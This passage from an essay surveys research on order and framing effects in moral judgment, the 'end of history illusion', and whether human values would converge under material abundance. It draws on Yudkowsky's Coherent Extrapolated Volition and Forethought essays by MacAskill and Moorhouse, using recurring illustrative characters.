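Order also affected which general principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, using a person's death to save others is worse than causing that death as a side effect, which would explain why pushing someone seems worse than flipping the switch. Philosophers who had just judged the two acts equivalent were less likely to accept the doctrine. Order also affected philosophers' views on moral luck, but not on harming versus failing to help. The pattern for non-philosophers was the opposite on all three principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call the evidence on principles tentative.

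In a later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to make the effect smaller. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to use that time to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

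This study also tested the effect of wording. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-quarter chance of saving all 800 and a three-quarter chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves

1/4 × 800 = 200.

When 600 lives are at risk, people tend to prefer a certain option if they read that 200 people will be saved, but prefer a gamble if they read that the same option means 400 will die.

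Order and wording swayed the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. The pause for reflection did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or who claimed expertise on those issues. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed these findings.

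In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of getting people to think harder: making them wait, offering them money, asking them to give reasons, and priming them to think analytically. Their five studies involved more than 1,800 people and used puzzles about knowledge and about how words refer to things. In one standard puzzle of this kind, a woman looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes, and readers must decide whether she *knows* that it is a barn. None of the four methods changed people's answers, and people who generally preferred careful thinking gave the same answers as everyone else.

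This does not show that reflection is useless. Byrd (2021), in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, notes that reflective reasoning correlates with better judgments in various domains, although people who reflect a lot may differ in other ways too. Kneer and colleagues also tested reflection only in the sense of attention and effort. Some philosophers mean more than that, such as a long conversation in which someone varies the examples and questions the answers. Mara might think about suffering by herself for an hour without changing her mind, then change it after a week of talking to former patients. Judging whether someone knows that a barn is a barn is also very different from judging what one wants out of life.

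The order effects bear more directly on theories of idealised values. Railton hoped that the order in which an improved person learned the facts would not affect what they ended up wanting. If the order of two short stories can affect which principles ethicists accept, it seems risky to assume that a person who learned millions of facts would end up wanting the same things whatever the order. The effect might fade as people learned more, but philosophers who already knew these cases well showed no sign of that.

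Question order could also matter in an interview about abundance, since Mara's first answer may influence her second. An interviewer could check this by varying the order from person to person.

### How much people expect to change

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) is the best-known research on whether people foresee changes in themselves. It uses answers from more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, collected mostly through the website of a popular television show. In the study on values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values from Schwartz's list. Some then rated them again as they thought they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

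The researchers compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing. For example, they compared the change 30-year-olds expected by age 40 with the change 40-year-olds remembered since age 30. The younger people predicted less change than the older people reported. The gap shrank with age but remained among people over 50. The researchers found similar gaps for personality, in a study of 7,519 people, and for preferences such as favourite music and best friends, in a study of 7,130. They concluded that people think they have finally become who they will always be.

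The mistake can cost money. In another of their studies, with 170 people, some said how much they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said how much they would pay to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play in the coming week. The researchers concluded that people overpay for the chance to enjoy their present tastes in the future.

If they are right, a person who insists that their values would survive abundance may be making a common mistake, so the prediction is weak evidence that they hold those values firmly. Ines predicts that her values would change. Since people generally expect too little change, she may have underestimated how different she would become. But expecting to change more than other people do does not mean that she holds her values more loosely.

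### Two problems with the comparison

Critics doubted that the research had shown an illusion. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, wrote that the illusion would be easier to believe in if the research had measured how much people actually change instead of relying on their memories. The same gap between remembered and predicted change would appear whether people exaggerated how much they had changed or underestimated how much they would change.

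Quoidbach and colleagues partly checked whether people accurately remember how much their personalities have changed. They used MIDUS, a national survey of American adults that had tested the personalities of 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where a higher number means less change, actual change in MIDUS scored 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, remembered change scored 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. So people's memories seemed about right, while their predictions seemed to underestimate change. The researchers did not make the same check for values.

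Other evidence suggests that values do shift over such periods. *Personality over time a historic review*, a 2021 post on the blog Replication Index, describes a study that Kelly began in the 1930s with engaged couples. Twenty years later, their scores on a values test matched their original scores less closely than scores usually do after one year. Some people, for instance, become more religious and others less religious.

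The other problem is statistical. Suppose Tomas rates security at 5 out of 9. He knows that in ten years he will rate it at either 3 or 7, and that these are equally likely. If he has to give one number as his prediction, 5 is a sensible answer, and it would count as predicting no change. But whichever way things go, his rating will have moved by 2 points. If c is his present rating, p his future rating, and E an average over what might happen, then the researchers measured

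predicted change = |c − E(p)| = |5 − 5| = 0

but remembered change is closer to

E|c − p| = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2.

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and it is larger whenever a rating might go either up or down. A population of people like Tomas, who know exactly how uncertain their future is, would seem to have the illusion.

Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated something like this problem. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" in the last ten years, or would change in the next ten. People again expected less change than those ten years older reported. This helps but may not solve the problem, because someone answering might picture only the most likely version of their future self and judge how different that person is, which would again leave out the uncertainty.

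Mara's forecast could hide uncertainty in the same way. She described one future, with friends and a cello, so the interviewer wouldn't know if she thought it only slightly more likely than running a choir for bereaved people.

### Predictions checked against what happened

Following the same people over time avoids relying on memory. Two teams did this using the MIDUS survey, in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years later, but the teams reached opposite conclusions. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people's satisfaction changed more, on average, than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that only 36% of people had predicted too little change, while 38% had predicted the right amount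 and 26% too much.

In the sample of 2,390 people that Busseri and Harris used, the average predicted change was 0.82 points and the average actual change was 0.97. Most people did not predict too little change, but among those who got the amount wrong, underestimates were more common than overestimates.

Busseri and Harris also thought it mattered which way people were wrong. They compared each person's prediction with how satisfied that person later was.

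| Age group | Less satisfied than predicted | As satisfied as predicted | More satisfied than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| Middle-aged | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Older | 28% | 32% | 40% |

Younger adults tended to expect too much improvement in their life satisfaction, and older adults too much decline. This finding is more secure than the one about the total amount of change, because the statistical problem does not affect it. If satisfaction were equally likely to rise or fall, the changes would cancel out in the average. But life satisfaction is not a value, and people might be better or worse at foreseeing changes in their values.

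The size of the effect may also depend on where people live. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research by Haas and Omura on about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and Americans, which found cultural differences in how prone people are to the effect.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed the values of two groups of students. They surveyed 155 American college students in December 2013 and again a year later, and another 203 students in May 2016, just before graduation, and again that September. Each time, the students rated Schwartz's ten values from 1 to 9. In each group's first survey they also predicted their later ratings, and in the second they tried to recall their earlier ones. The researchers did the same for personality and, in the second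 group, for scores on a short quiz.

Across all these measures, the students changed more than they had predicted, by 0.72 standard deviations on average, and more than they later remembered, by 0.51. If people also underestimate how much they changed when they look back over a whole decade, the 2013 research understated how far predictions fell short, because it compared them with older people's memories.

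Some of the measured change was probably not real, however. A student who rated tradition at 6 in May and 5 in September may have been in a different mood. Van Deth's Dutch respondents similarly moved between categories while their underlying priorities stayed fairly stable. The students made their predictions in the same sitting as their first ratings, so this noise did not affect the predictions. Only a ten-question personality test did not show the general pattern. In a separate sample, scores on that test two weeks apart correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the shorter personality test, as one would expect if unreliable answers accounted for part of the apparent change.

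Molouki and colleagues' other main finding is that, on most measures, about as many students declined as improved, but far fewer had predicted a decline. Noise is a less likely explanation for this finding. They counted increases as improvements and decreases as declines because a separate group of 100 people said they would be pleased if nine of the ten values (all except conformity) became more important to them, and displeased if those values became less important. On the shorter personality test in the first group, students who went down by about 12 points out of 100 had expected to go up by nearly 4, while those who went up by 13 had expected to go up by about 8.

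Ines fits this pattern well. She expects to become embarrassed by national rivalry, and she seems to think more highly of that future self than of her present one. People often predict improvements in themselves that never happen, and that alone is a reason to trust her forecast somewhat less.

Mara's forecast is more unusual, because people seldom predict their own decline and most would see a loss of concern for suffering as one. She may be franker than most, or she may not see the change as a decline, because she expects her concern to become dormant rather than disappear.

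No one in these experiments rated their values from an imagined world of abundance. The students looked ahead a year at most, and the others looked ahead ten years of ordinary life. Researchers could easily adapt the design by asking people to rate their values as they are now, as they expect them to be after ten ordinary years, and as they expect them to be after ten years of abundance. The difference between the last two ratings would show how much imagining abundance adds to the change people expect anyway. Asking for the present ratings again two weeks later would show how much of any difference was noise.

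Such an experiment would still measure only what people expect. Gilbert has advised people trying to predict what they will want to look at others already living in the future they imagine. For Mara, the nearest examples are people who grew up secure or became rich by luck.

### When a change looks like the real person emerging

The charge that somebody never deeply held a value usually comes from someone else, who has values too. In 2014, Newman, Bloom and Knobe studied how people judge changes in others. According to Molouki and colleagues' summary, people connect improvements, but not declines, with a person's core identity, or "true self".

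Suppose Ines did stop caring about her nation's standing. A friend who hates national rivalry might say that the old ambition was never really her. Her former colleague at the ministry might say that comfort had spoiled her. Both know about the jobs she turned down and the holidays she spent arguing for her country. If they judge as Newman, Bloom and Knobe's finding suggests, they disagree because they approve of different things, and neither has learned anything new about how firmly she held the value.

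Parfit's young Russian expected the same kind of dispute. He called his older self corrupted, but a neighbouring landowner might have said that his socialism was a phase and that he had really been a sensible man all along.

The finding is about true selves, which is not exactly the same as sincerity. An observer could accept that Ines held her ambition firmly for thirty years and still think it was never part of who she really was. The finding also doesn't show that her friend is wrong, since people can approve of a change and also have good evidence that the old value was shallow. But the friend should be able to point to that evidence, such as a time when helping her country meant giving something up and Ines refused.

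Observers can test their judgment for political bias by reversing the example. Suppose Ines had instead predicted losing her concern for refugees, after the same thirty years and sacrifices. If her friend would call that a sad change rather than a sign that she had never cared about refugees, then the friend's verdict on her patriotism depends on the friend's politics.

Ines could be making the same mistake about herself. She thinks her future embarrassment would be a sign of maturity, which tempts her to decide that the patriotism was never really hers. She could ask whether she would reason the same way about a change she dreaded, such as no longer loving the language she grew up with.

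## Whether different people's values would come together under abundance

Ines's friend hates national rivalry, and her former colleague at the ministry has devoted his life to it. After decades in a world without scarcity, they might have nothing left to argue about. Disagreement would probably shrink once everybody had enough if rival values are mostly products of scarcity, or if most people hold them loosely, but it would probably last if many people are committed to their values.

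However, people who hold their values loosely may not come to agree. Ten neighbours could each drop a half-hearted cause and choose a new one that none of the others chose. Committed people can also come to agree, if their commitments rest on beliefs about facts. Ines works hard for her nation's standing because she thinks it keeps the country safe, and a diplomat in a rival country may do the same for his. If both learned that their countries were permanently safe, they could stop competing. Predicting agreement therefore requires knowing what would make people's values more alike, as well as how firmly they hold them now.

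### Mistakes that reflection could correct

On the hopeful view, people already have similar values and disagree because of errors. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Mara might favour it while another nurse fears that families would pressure elderly patients. If a long study showed what families did, the two nurses could agree without changing their values.

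In an online discussion, one participant argued that most values people consider bad come from mistakes about the world or about moral philosophy, which reflection should correct. Another asked why this would not also apply to a machine built to want only paperclips, which could presumably learn every fact and still want them. A third suggested that people might be just as mistaken about their good values. In that case, reflection could weaken compassion as easily as cruelty.

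*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this would not be helping Fred by giving him box A.

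In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says he is doing it to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants. If many conflicts come from feelings people would rather not have, this kind of reflection could end a good number of them.

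Yudkowsky includes growing up together because he does not want to predict what people would become if each made their decisions alone. People influence one another, and sometimes make each other kinder, but this influence makes any agreement harder to interpret. After a thousand years of conversation, two people might agree because one had better arguments or because they had grown fond of each other, and neither reason would show that they had wanted the same things all along.

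Yudkowsky's proposal does not assume that everyone would agree, and it allows for wishes that are unpredictable, that contradict each other, or that a person's present self could not understand. In his account, people's wishes cohere when many of them strongly want the same thing and few strongly object. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He would require more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly has the AI act only as far as most people's improved selves would predictably want the same things. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. His proposal is a plan for using whatever agreement exists, and it gives little evidence of how much there would be.

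### People who would rather not reflect

Wei Dai replied to the hopeful forum participant that people's mistakes are not innocent, because he thinks people are motivated to hold certain false beliefs as part of the status games they play. He described an intelligent, successful person he had known for years who had believed that two thirds of everyone would die from taking Covid vaccines. In his view, many people don't want to find out whether their values would survive full information, and actively protect those values from examination. In the past, people gained standing in their group by going to church constantly and refusing to talk to sceptics. He worries that people will one day seek the same standing by asking obedient AI systems to make their beliefs permanent.

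Abundance need not change this, because a man who earns respect by never doubting still has a group to impress when food is free. With more leisure, people might divide into more groups, so that a cellist, a chess player and a diplomat could each be admired in their own. But people also rank the groups, and the world's best player of an obscure video game may still envy the hundredth-best tennis player.

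Wei Dai's reply is about what people would actually do, whereas Yudkowsky asks what they would want if they reflected. The reply still poses a problem for Yudkowsky's plan, which takes account of the kind of person each of us wishes to be, because some people wish for a purer faith. They might end up more or less devout depending on whether the procedure first gave them more knowledge or the stronger faith they had asked for.

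### Wanting whatever is good

Forethought examines a demanding kind of agreement, which it calls widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay thought this so likely that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future.

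The essay argues against them, partly by distinguishing two ways of wanting to do good. Mara wants to relieve suffering and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would switch to something else on learning that it was better, philosophers would say that she wants to do good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do whatever is best. If she would carry on relieving suffering regardless, she wants to do good *de re*, meaning that she wants to do that particular thing. Ines's loyalty to her country is probably *de re*, since she would hardly transfer it to another country on learning that the other country deserved more admiration.

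The kind of convergence Forethought describes requires people to want whatever is best. People who are committed to their values may not want this, because they already have something specific in mind, and people who hold their values loosely may not want it either. Tomas, for example, could lose interest in joints without ever wondering what would be best for the world.

Forethought doubts that many people would follow advice from a wiser version of themselves. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead. Hearing the wiser self's reasons may not help much. The essay compares explaining them to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

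### Advice, wealth and patience

The essay imagines a world where artificial general intelligence supplies both advice and abundance. Each person could run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years. This should remove many factual errors and slips in reasoning. But people who started from different convictions and trusted different ways of reflecting might still disagree, and even one person's reflections can reach different conclusions.

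Wealth might make people more generous, because most wants for oneself wear off faster than the wish to help others. To illustrate, suppose that spending c dollars on herself is worth 100,000 × ln(c) to a woman, and that each dollar she gives away is worth 1 to her. Her next dollar of spending on herself is then worth

100,000 / c,

which falls to 1 when c reaches $100,000. She keeps that much and gives away the rest. On $50,000 she gives nothing, on $1 million she gives 90%, and on $1 billion she gives 99.99%. If she cared a hundred times less about others, she would keep $10 million but still give away 99% of her billion. A concern too weak to affect anything she does today could direct nearly all her spending in abundance.

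Forethought accepts that extreme wealth would go to whichever wants weaken most slowly as they are met, but says these may not be generous. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies, or insist on having more giant works of art than a rival. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is only weak evidence, according to the essay, and the giving figure leaves out money they intend to give later.

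Commenting on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a reader called OscarD suggested that people who are richer, happier and wiser have more time and emotional capacity to think about ethics. OscarD also suggested that ending the worst childhood abuse and deprivation might prevent some of the worst values. Moorhouse partly agreed, but noted that the very rich still have other ways to spend their leisure than thinking about ethics, and that they still respond to social competition.

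Patience could also affect which values dominate. People who save grow richer than people who spend, and those who care about future generations have a reason to save. But a patient person can also be selfish or devoted to a terrible cause. And people might make the most important decisions before the savers had become much richer.

### Why agreement could break down

Scarcity can hide disagreement as well as cause it. Mara and Ines might both vote for a new hospital today, Mara because it would relieve pain and Ines because a healthy population makes a country strong. Once everyone had the means that nearly all aims require, people would have to argue about the aims. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay, makes this point about theories of wellbeing. Money, education and health are worth providing now whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied desires, or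 things such as knowledge and friendship. A very advanced society could instead create beings who felt constant bliss and had no friends or knowledge, which some people would consider wonderful and others a terrible waste.

Forethought doubts that the shift towards self-expression in industrialised countries would continue under abundance. The trend may be an accident of which countries became powerful, a product of economies that need human labour, or a result of pressure to fit in with trading partners. Pressure can change even sincere convictions. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

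OscarD thought that a few people who sincerely look for moral truth might, over time, change everyone else's values through a small but steady influence. Moorhouse worried that bad ideas might spread better than true ones. OscarD answered that the few would still have some effect unless ideas spread better *because* they were false, which he thought unlikely.

Forethought's main argument starts from two possibilities about morality. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, people may well come to believe them, but Forethought expects most people to find them strange, even alien. If believing a moral claim always motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning inconvenient ones. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth and carry on as before, like people who believe they should give more to charity but never do.

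If there are no such truths, nothing outside people makes their values converge. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to decide which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought sees no reason to expect them to reach the same answers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse also model the walks as completely random, and the typical distance between two people then grows with the square root of time. After 100 random one-metre steps, each person is typically √100 = 10 metres from the start and √200 ≈ 14 metres from the other. Moorhouse accepted OscarD's point that the choice of a two-dimensional walk was arbitrary, but both thought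 the general effect would hold in more dimensions.

This assumes that they walk independently, which people who talk to each other do not. If ρ is the correlation between their steps, then after n steps they are typically

√(2n(1 − ρ))

metres apart. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about 4.5 metres after 100 steps instead of 14. Growing up together would therefore slow the separation considerably. But the gap would keep widening unless they moved in perfect step or something drew them both towards the same place, as better arguments might.

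*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a published reply, objects that the essay assumes without argument that reflection is how people would reach correct moral views, if there are any. If people learn compassion mainly by living near others in hardship, they might have little to learn it from in an abundant world without hardship, even with endless time to think.

Forethought's argument seems strong against the idea that people would agree exactly. Exact agreement matters to the argument because, according to the companion essay, a single moral error could lose most of the future's potential value. People could disagree far less than they do now and still not agree exactly. Mara and Ines, for example, can stop quarrelling without settling which kind of brain feels the most pleasure. One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim at such a narrow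 ideal, which by the essay's own account people will probably miss, instead of making society better at moving towards improvements.

Commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), Carl Shulman argued that if the future's value is so fragile, even a successful effort to improve it will leave many other things wrong. He thought much more was at stake in worlds where knowledge, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right. MacAskill agreed as far as convergence was concerned. This is a reason to protect such a world if it is possible, but it does not make convergence more likely.

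### What plenty, space and trade could settle

Suppose Mara and Ines live in the same town in a world without scarcity, and Ines still cares about her nation, though she predicted she would stop. Some of their old conflicts would be over. They used to disagree about whether the government should pay for a pain clinic or an embassy, and now it can easily pay for both.

Ines and Mara might still disagree about the national day, when Ines wants parades and Mara wants quiet. More money would not help, but more space would, because Mara could spend the day in a town without parades. Space can settle most disputes between people like those Moorhouse describes in the discussion thread, who are satisfied if their own "neck of the woods" is how they want it and the rest of the world avoids what they find morally repugnant.

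Abundance would not settle a dispute about a traditional festival in which riders chase bulls until the bulls collapse. Mara minds the animals' suffering wherever it happens, so moving away would only stop her from seeing it. More space would not help Ines and a rival diplomat either, because each wants their own country to be the most admired in the world. Both conflicts come from what these people want, so they could continue however rich everyone became.

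| Conflict | Would plenty end it? | Would living apart end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pain clinic or embassy | Yes | Not needed |
| Parades or quiet | No | Yes |
| Suffering at the festival | No | No |
| Which country is most admired | No | No |

Trade might still help with the festival. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so he starts recycling and she stops dropping litter. Similarly, Mara could offer to play the cello at the opening ceremony every year if the town used mechanical bulls. If Ines cares about the ceremony and not about the animals, both would gain.

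People's values can be very similar and still be hard to reconcile. Forethought imagines two people who both value worship but follow different gods. They seem to have a lot in common, yet each would probably gain more from a bargain with an environmentalist, who wants something else entirely.

On a much larger scale, one group could turn the Milky Way into a comfortable, free society while another filled distant galaxies with as much happiness as possible. Forethought thinks that this kind of trade, between people whose values have only partly converged, is the most likely route to a mostly great future. But it notes that abundance could also make trade harder. Once people have satisfied the wants that weaken as they get more, they may be left with only the wants that don't, and two groups that each want every galaxy have little to exchange.

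Weak values that many people share could also count for more if people acted together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that each would rather not pay for alone. Suppose 1,000 people each have a dollar. Each values a dollar spent on themselves at 1 and a dollar spent on ending factory farming at 0.01. Acting alone, they all spend the money on themselves. If they all agree to give it, each of them gets

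1,000 × 0.01 = 10,

which is ten times better by their own standards. They can make this agreement without caring any more about animals than they did before.

Bargaining also invites threats. Somebody who knew how much Mara hates suffering could threaten to cause some unless she gave up her house. Her commitment makes her easier to exploit. If she refused and the person carried out the threat, the world would be worse than if they had never met. Forethought fears that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. In the forum summary, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10% of what it could be.

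For trade to protect a value, somebody with power must hold it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a very specific and perhaps unlikely set of conditions, since only some people would have correct moral views and those people would also need significant power. It is less likely still if few people rule. If one person in ten shares Mara's concern for animals, a single ruler chosen at random has a 10% chance of sharing it, while a council of 20 has a

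1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

chance of including at least one person who does. OscarD pointed out that a small group could also, by luck, contain unusually many such people. But the first one probably matters most, because a single councillor who cared about the bulls could offer the others something for sparing them.
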